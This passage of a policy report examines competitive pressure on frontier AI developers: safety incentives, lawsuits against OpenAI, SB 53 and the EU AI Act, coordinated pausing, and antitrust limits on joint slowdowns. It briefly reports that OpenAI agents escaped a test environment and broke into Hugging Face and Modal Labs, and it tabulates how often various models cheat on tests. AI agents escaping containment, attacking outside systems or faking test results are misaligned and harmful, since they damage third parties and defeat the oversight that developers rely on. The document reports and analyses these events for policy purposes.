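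| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 5% at most |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 9% |

The two developers with the lowest rates sell the most, but this is poor evidence that customers reward honesty. The spending figures are from September, before the three models with the lowest rates came out in November and before the results were published in December. The companies with the most skilled researchers may build models that are both more capable and better behaved, in which case low rates and high sales would go together even if buyers cared only about capability. Google's two models differ from each other far more than its newer one differs from rivals' models, so a single rate per company means little.

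A better test would be to track whether Grok 4.7 users switched, after Gray Swan's results came out, to a model with the same price and ability but a lower cheating rate. If they did, that would suggest they were willing to change models to get less cheating.

Customers have their own reasons to avoid AI agents that cheat. A company that asks an agent to repair a program does not want it to fake the test results. The company has much less reason to pay for a lower risk of a pandemic, because most of the harm would fall on others. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm, of which only $200,000 would fall on paying customers. The safeguard is worth having, but those customers would together pay at most a fifth of its cost.

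Safeguards can also raise prices. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. If a developer spent $5 of a $10 price on inference and monitored all customer traffic at that rate, its costs would rise by $1. A rival without monitoring could charge 10% less and make the same profit. The market therefore probably rewards reliability much more than protection against rare disasters.

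### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that its customers would ignore. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

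California's suit of 16 November alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. This case could matter more for the race between developers, because the harm occurred during OpenAI's own testing and affected another company. If California wins, developers will have a reason to spend more on containing models before release, even though few customers would notice or pay for it.

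Based on the models of liability, a developer may still race if being first is worth more than the expected penalty. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, so a $100 million penalty would equal less than one day's revenue. Orders to change how a company tests or sells its AI models could have more effect than a fine of that size.

Suing one company could also put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, at least until a judgment shows what courts expect of all of them. OpenAI published a good deal about the Hugging Face incident, but a company may disclose less if it expects to be sued over an accident.

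### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. The directors can therefore delay a profitable model for safety reasons with less fear that shareholders will sue them.

Public benefit corporation status allows a company to be cautious but does little to require it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is being reckless cannot use this law. In a listed company, shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

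Anthropic's stock market listing may have the opposite effect. The company earns about $185 million a day, so a four-week delay that cost it 5% of its sales would lose about $260 million. A 1% fall in its $1.5 trillion valuation would cost shareholders $15 billion. If investors took a delay as a sign that Anthropic was losing the lead, shareholders, including employees who own shares, could lose far more than the company lost in sales.

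Investors can sue Anthropic over misleading statements in its securities filing, which can make the company more careful about what it claims. On 5 November, METR published its estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress and found that the company's August risk report had understated it. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in the amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing does not prove that METR or securities law caused the disclosure. Investors who sue can recover money for having been misled, but the law gives them no claim over the danger itself.

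### Employees who leave

Skilled researchers are scarce, so employees can put pressure on a developer by leaving or threatening to. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

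By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

The departures may have influenced OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company was considering slowing down after resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about its agents' break-ins. A few days later Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI had already slowed some training in August, before these resignations, so the break-ins were probably the more important cause.

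On 8 October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If enough of them left at once, the companies might have to slow down, but if only a few leave, the companies can replace them with people who worry less about safety, and the public loses informed critics inside the companies.

Employees who stay need to be able to object. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, and it lets them report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously. In July 2026 it restricted access to its full risk reports, citing its growth and the sensitivity of the information. At least 200 employees now receive the full reports, and the rest of its regularly cleared staff receive a version with a few passages removed.

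### How far the law lets standards fall

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law does not set a level of safety. A developer can weaken its framework openly, as Anthropic did in February, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law makes it illegal to drop a safeguard quietly while still advertising it.

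The European Union requires more. Under its AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code of practice is one way to comply. METR (2025), which compares the two sets of rules, notes that companies that sign the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. That standard can rise as research improves, and it should not fall just because one rival becomes careless. Its weakness is that regulators have to decide what counts as state of the art when most of the experts work for the companies.

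The rules also differ in which models they cover and what a breach can cost:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model counts | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic makes $1 million in sales about every eight minutes, while 3% of a year's sales would be about $2 billion. California's compute threshold may also exclude many leading models, since Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but SB 53 would not require a report on a model below the threshold.

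The laws have had some effect on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

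OpenAI keeps its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond them. If competition increased, OpenAI could weaken the voluntary document much more easily than the legal one.

A legal duty also removes part of the reason for rival clauses, because a company that has to pay for a safeguard no longer loses customers to competitors that skip it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to create such duties by requiring frontier developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. These rules could favour OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, but they would also apply to OpenAI, which could not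 suspend them in response to a competitor's carelessness.

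## Joint slowdowns, antitrust law and the number of developers

In 2026 the leading developers began to discuss slowing down together, without waiting for a law to make them all do it. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind had publicly backed the idea. Turning it into an agreement is harder, partly because an agreement among rivals to delay their products may violate antitrust law.

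### From a call for a pause to a shared promise

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

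The US government was already holding back some models. In April, the Trump administration had taken on what Axios calls the role of "industry gatekeeper" because of Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. In June, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 until July because of export controls, and the government reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. Officials dealt with each company separately, so rivals did not have to agree on anything.

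On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A week later, employees of the leading developers published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had also signed. SmarterX, an AI education company, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief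 scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signatories.

The petition calls for the ability to slow AI development but doesn't call for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises that distinction because it let many more people sign. It also makes a signature weak evidence of what an employee or executive would accept if a slowdown cost the company money.

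Altman said that the break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Between the two pauses, pressure for a joint slowdown grew. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead authors of three state AI safety laws urged all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

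*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis each endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

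Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was right but the details needed work. He had favoured an international body for years. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that he wanted an international centre for AI safety research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day an organisation that audits AI much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

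Altman's version of pacing is modest. He said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring take time and money. A developer can claim to be pacing itself under this definition even if its models are improving faster than ever.

### What rivals did while OpenAI paused

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as the August pause was due to end. During the second pause, it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and at the end of the month Google gave selected customers access to Gemini 4 Argon. No rival appears to have announced a matching pause.

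This supports the petitioners' claim that a company that stops alone should not expect others to follow. It is less clear that stopping did OpenAI much harm, because its best model still ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index in late November.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly half the seven weeks a typical top model has spent in first place. But OpenAI stopped only some of its work in August, and it kept selling its existing models during both pauses. Its rivals' launches came from earlier training, so the launch dates don't show whether anyone sped up to take advantage. The episode therefore shows that a leading developer can interrupt training for two weeks and remain a leader. No developer has tried a six-month pause, which would be a much harder test.

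Some restraint has spread from one developer to another. Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise within hours. Such a promise does little to weaken a company's position against its rivals. Slowing research weakens it more, so other developers are less likely to copy a company that does so.

### A trigger that everyone can measure

Companies that agree to slow down "when necessary" will disagree about when that is. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a trigger based on tests:

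1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers study the capability and prepare safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to enforce this. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or appoint one auditor to test everyone's models. A government could also make the tests and pauses compulsory.

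The scheme works best for a specific danger that a test can detect reliably. False alarms are a problem because one failed test stops every developer. Suppose five developers each test six models a year and a test wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time. The chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Repeating a failed test before the other developers have to stop would greatly reduce that chance.

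The petitioners worry mostly about automated research, where the natural trigger is the speed of progress. According to SmarterX, the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy includes a doubling of the rate of progress. But some of METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up were below a factor of 2 and others were above it, so a pact with that trigger would have left the companies arguing over whether they had reached it.

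Training compute is easier to count, but it is a poor substitute, since a limit at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. It might be better to choose an evaluator in advance and let it decide from several measures. The companies would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, but they could not each pick the measure that suited them.

### Checking that rivals have slowed down

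Each company also needs to know that the others are keeping their promise. A developer can stop releasing models but keep improving them in private, so watching releases is not enough.

Watching data centres from outside would not help much either. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so it could have completed such a run in about five weeks with 5% of them. The other chips would have kept serving customers, and total electricity use would have looked normal.

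Inspectors therefore need to see what the chips are doing. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a start, but a joint slowdown would need similar access at every participating company for as long as it lasted.

A single organisation could inspect all the participants and tell each company whether the others were complying, without revealing their methods or release plans. This would protect trade secrets and reduce the antitrust risk from rivals sharing their plans.

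### Followers, China and open weights

A joint slowdown has to include every developer that could overtake the leaders while it lasts, or the leaders will speed up again. A small company that is two years behind can continue at full speed without threatening them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to take part, and Meta and xAI probably do too if the slowdown is to last a year or more. Musk endorsed the idea, and Meta's chief AI scientist signed the petition, but neither act commits xAI or Meta to anything.

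Chinese developers are a harder problem. In September, Berkowitz found no similar change of mind in China. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because beyond that, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead.

Suppose the leading American developers are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals and halve their pace for a year. They would make six months' worth of progress at the old speed while their rivals made twelve, which would erase the lead. But followers learn from leaders by copying their methods and training on their models' outputs. If the slowdown also cut the followers' pace by a quarter, they would make only nine months' progress and the leaders would still be three months ahead. How long democracies can slow down on their own therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American models,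 which is disputed.

Amodei would seek agreements with China too. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out the four levels he described, starting with the most feasible:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself
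- a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is useful, but it makes inspection look too easy, because satellites could count missile silos, whereas a training run can look like ordinary business. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford who studies technology regulation, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" at present.

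A slowdown also has to deal with open weights. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model close to the frontier, anyone with enough chips can continue training it, and it cannot be recalled under a later agreement. American companies disagree about what to do. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign an open letter on open-weight models in July. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated banning them but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. An agreement could limit the release of only the most dangerous models, but the best open weights come from Chinese developers, so this would also require an agreement with China.

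### Why a safety agreement can break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

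An agreement to delay better models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, and it would keep prices higher for customers. The OECD found that the price of a given quality of language model has been halving about every year. At that rate, a joint delay of three months would leave customers paying about 19% more than they otherwise would.

The companies would answer that the delay makes everyone safer, but American courts may refuse to consider that defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

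Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition but allows a wider defence. Companies can justify a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only necessary restrictions, and leaves substantial competition. A joint four-week delay to fix a serious security flaw might meet these conditions, but a general limit on progress would be hard to justify because the companies would have to show that no milder restriction would work.

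The table gives the usual treatment of different kinds of cooperation. The details of an agreement can change the result.

| What the companies do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One slows down by its own decision | Lawful | Lawful |
| They agree on how to test models | Usually lawful if the process is open and fair | Usually lawful if the process is open and nobody has to use the standard |
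| They warn one another of a new danger | Often lawful, but riskier if they reveal prices or release plans | Often lawful, with the same risk |
| They agree to delay models or limit training | High risk, and safety may be no defence | High risk, unless the agreement meets the four conditions |
| Each obeys a government order | No agreement, so Section 1 does not apply | Generally lawful if the order leaves no choice |

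Authorities have reason to distrust rivals who agree on the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers differ from the carmakers in proposing to hold back technology that may endanger the public rather than protect it, but a regulator cannot easily tell the two kinds of agreement apart when rivals meet in secret.

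### The lawsuit of September 2026

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the executives knew about the legal risk and went ahead.

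Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, since companies that merely announce similar plans have not necessarily agreed on anything. But the three companies could have worked together on safety tests without agreeing to delay their models. The plaintiffs also have to show that a slowdown harmed them, and the evidence for a slowdown is weak because the companies released models even more often that autumn.

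Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. If a court found that a joint delay had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion, so a company's lawyers may advise it to avoid even lawful talks. The plaintiffs also used Amodei's request as evidence, which gives other executives a reason not to ask for permission in public.

### Waivers, exemptions and advance guidance

Companies can already ask US officials whether they would challenge a plan. The Justice Department responds with business review letters and the Federal Trade Commission with advisory opinions, but neither stops consumers from suing. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

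An older American law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects registered joint research projects from triple damages and requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason. In 2004, Congress extended it to organisations that develop standards. The law could help companies that design safety tests together, but it would do little for a joint slowdown because it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the participants' other research.

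There is little general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told them that American technology companies and former antitrust officials wanted guidance on collaborations involving AI. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted a strong American AI industry but not unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

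*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. The Commission's limited safe harbour for standards that competitors set together covers only sustainability. Constantin correctly concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant. However, the Commission can issue informal guidance letters on new questions, although these do not bind courts.

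Two different requests for antitrust relief circulated in the United States in 2026. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could have certain conversations about safety. Each company would still be free to release its next model when it liked. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. This exemption would be much more valuable to the companies than the waiver, and much more dangerous to their customers.

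Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. But Congress had not enacted any exemption by 18 September, as the plaintiffs in California pointed out.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found almost no support for a special exemption. Most contributors thought that ordinary antitrust law could handle real safety cooperation, but they wanted prompt guidance from the agencies. One contributor, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators could legally weigh safety against competition. Another thought that companies had the wrong incentives and that the government should regulate AI directly.

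Critics of the companies were harsher. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set limits for everybody. Gomez would have reason to fear such a deal because he runs a smaller competitor, but that is also why his objection deserves attention.

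Antitrust guidance on talks and tests seems a better first step than a broad exemption. The companies could warn each other about dangerous model behaviour and agree on how to measure it, which they would need to do before any slowdown. Officials could withdraw the guidance if the companies abused it. A broad exemption would make sense only if a government body approved each limit and ended it when the danger had passed.

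### Private agreements and government orders

A government can avoid most of the antitrust problem by ordering each developer to slow down, because the companies are then obeying the law rather than agreeing with one another. They can lobby for the order together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

Official encouragement gives much weaker protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that their scheme to raise petrol prices was legal because federal officials had known about and accepted it. By the same reasoning, AI companies could not defend a pact by showing that state lawmakers had urged them to make it. They would need a law that clearly authorised the pact and officials who supervised it.

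Government orders also have weaknesses. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. An order can also be hasty or politically motivated, and a government that decides which models may go on sale has great power over companies that criticise it. Published tests and a right of appeal would limit that power.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, doubted that the companies needed the government and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Otherwise, he wrote, their proposal would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. Antitrust law allows each company to slow down on its own, but a company that did so could lose ground to competitors. Companies that agree to slow down together risk a lawsuit. Sacks's challenge is a fair test of whether the companies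 will spend more on their own safety, but not of whether they believe a joint slowdown is necessary.

### The case for fewer developers

A developer with a long lead can spend a month on extra tests without losing first place. If only two or three companies were close to the frontier, each might have more time, and they would find it easier to agree on a slowdown. Three companies form three pairs that need to trust each other, while eight form 28. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to watch.

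With fewer developers, there are also fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of having a dangerous model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 27% with three developers and 57% with eight.

But these advantages depend on how the number of developers falls. A merger between the two leaders would give the merged company a longer lead, whereas the failure of a distant follower would change nothing among the leaders. Formal models give conflicting results on whether adding competitors beyond two makes a race worse. Even a small group can race very hard when its members are close together, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are.

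### The case for more developers

More competition has helped customers, who now pay far less for a given quality than they did in 2024. It also protects them when a supplier fails. If three equally large developers serve the market and one has to withdraw its model for a week, a third of users need a replacement, whereas all users would need one if there were only a single developer. Having more developers makes an accident at one of them more likely, but it limits the damage from many kinds of accident.

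That protection is weaker if the developers share cloud providers or train their models on one another's outputs, since one fault could affect several of them. It also does not apply to a danger that spreads beyond the developer's customers, such as someone using a stolen model to help make a weapon.

The other argument for more developers is that a company that alone controlled the strongest AI could decide who may use it and on what terms, and governments would depend on its advice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Limits on progress tend to preserve the existing order, so a sincere leader and a selfish one could propose the same slowdown. It would therefore be unwise to let the leader design it.

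The argument for having few developers at the very top has some merit for rare, catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify protecting those developers from competition in everything else they sell. For example, a developer doesn't need a monopoly in office assistants to have time to test a model for biological risks.

### What easier entry means for safety

Competition authorities want new companies to be able to get chips, data and customers. For example, they investigate whether cloud partnerships could let the owners of data centres shut rivals out. If the authorities succeeded, the effect on safety would not be the same everywhere.

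Most entry happens below the frontier. A company that builds a cheaper coding assistant on someone else's open-weight model pushes down prices, but it doesn't threaten to build a better model than Anthropic's next one. A competition authority can encourage this kind of entry with little effect on the race. Helping a fourth or fifth company reach the frontier would probably increase the pressure on the leaders, and would also give customers another supplier and the public another check on the leaders' power.

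Making it easier to change supplier helps small developers win business, but it also makes it riskier to delay a release. If customers can move all their work to a rival in a day, a company that postpones a release for more tests may lose them in the first week. Authorities can still pursue such measures, but they have stronger grounds for pairing them with safety rules.

Rules that bind every developer remove much of this conflict. If each one must test its strongest models for the same 20 business days, none falls behind by testing, and a new competitor gives customers more choice without tempting the others to skip the tests. The companies also need no agreement among themselves that antitrust law could forbid. By November, Amodei too was proposing principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, alongside steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

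Rules that apply to all developers still favour large companies if compliance has a high fixed cost. A testing programme costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a sixth of Moonshot's in June 2026. Applying the most expensive duties only to models with dangerous capabilities would spare most small developers, and a public testing laboratory could reduce the cost for the rest.

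Companies would also still compete on anything the rules did not cover. A 20-day minimum for testing gives no company a reason to test for 30 days, and a rule about releases does not limit how a developer uses a model internally. Developers in countries without similar rules could continue as before. National rules can therefore resolve most of the conflict between competition and safety for products that companies sell at home, but addressing a race to automate AI research would require rules that cover companies' internal work and apply across borders.
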